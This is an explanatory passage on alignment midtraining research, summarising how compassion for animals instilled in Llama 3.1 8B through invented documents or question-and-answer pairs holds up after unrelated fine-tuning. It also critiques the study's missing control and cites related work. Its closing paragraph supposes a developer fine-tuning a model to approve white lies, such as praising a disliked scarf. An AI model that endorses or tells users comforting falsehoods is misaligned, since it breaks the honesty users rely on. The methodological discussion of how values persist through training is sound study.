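Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied how later training affects a moral value. They taught one copy of Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals with about 2,500 invented documents and another with a similar number of questions and answers. The documents described institutions that considered animal welfare and benefited from doing so, and AI systems that naturally developed empathy, but didn't tell the model to care about animals. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. A judge model scored the copies' answers to 26 new questions about animal welfare.

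| | Before further training | After 2,500 unrelated examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Learned from questions and answers | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, though they also contained about 27 times as much training text. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, that advantage was gone. But the question-and-answer copy's score rose by 11 points during this training, which had nothing to do with animals, so the score must partly reflect how well a model answers questions in general. Without a copy trained only on the unrelated examples, we can't tell whether either copy kept any of its compassion.

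Another of their experiments did include a control, a copy of the model trained on documents about urban density. The animal documents made the model more compassionate towards people than the control was, even though those documents never mentioned people, and the difference remained after further training. This suggests that a value can fade on the questions closest to its training but persist on others, although the experiment used only one small model and a 15-question test.

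Korbak and colleagues, cited in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that training a model on documents about alignment raised its scores in situations like those in the documents, but the gain disappeared in more realistic situations or after the model learned to reason.

The white-lie developer could train the fine-tuned copy and its control on the same few thousand unrelated examples, then compare them again. If the difference in approval fell from 40 points to 5, the new judgment would probably not last through the company's next routine update. Until then, the change would still affect the answers given to users who asked about a scarf.
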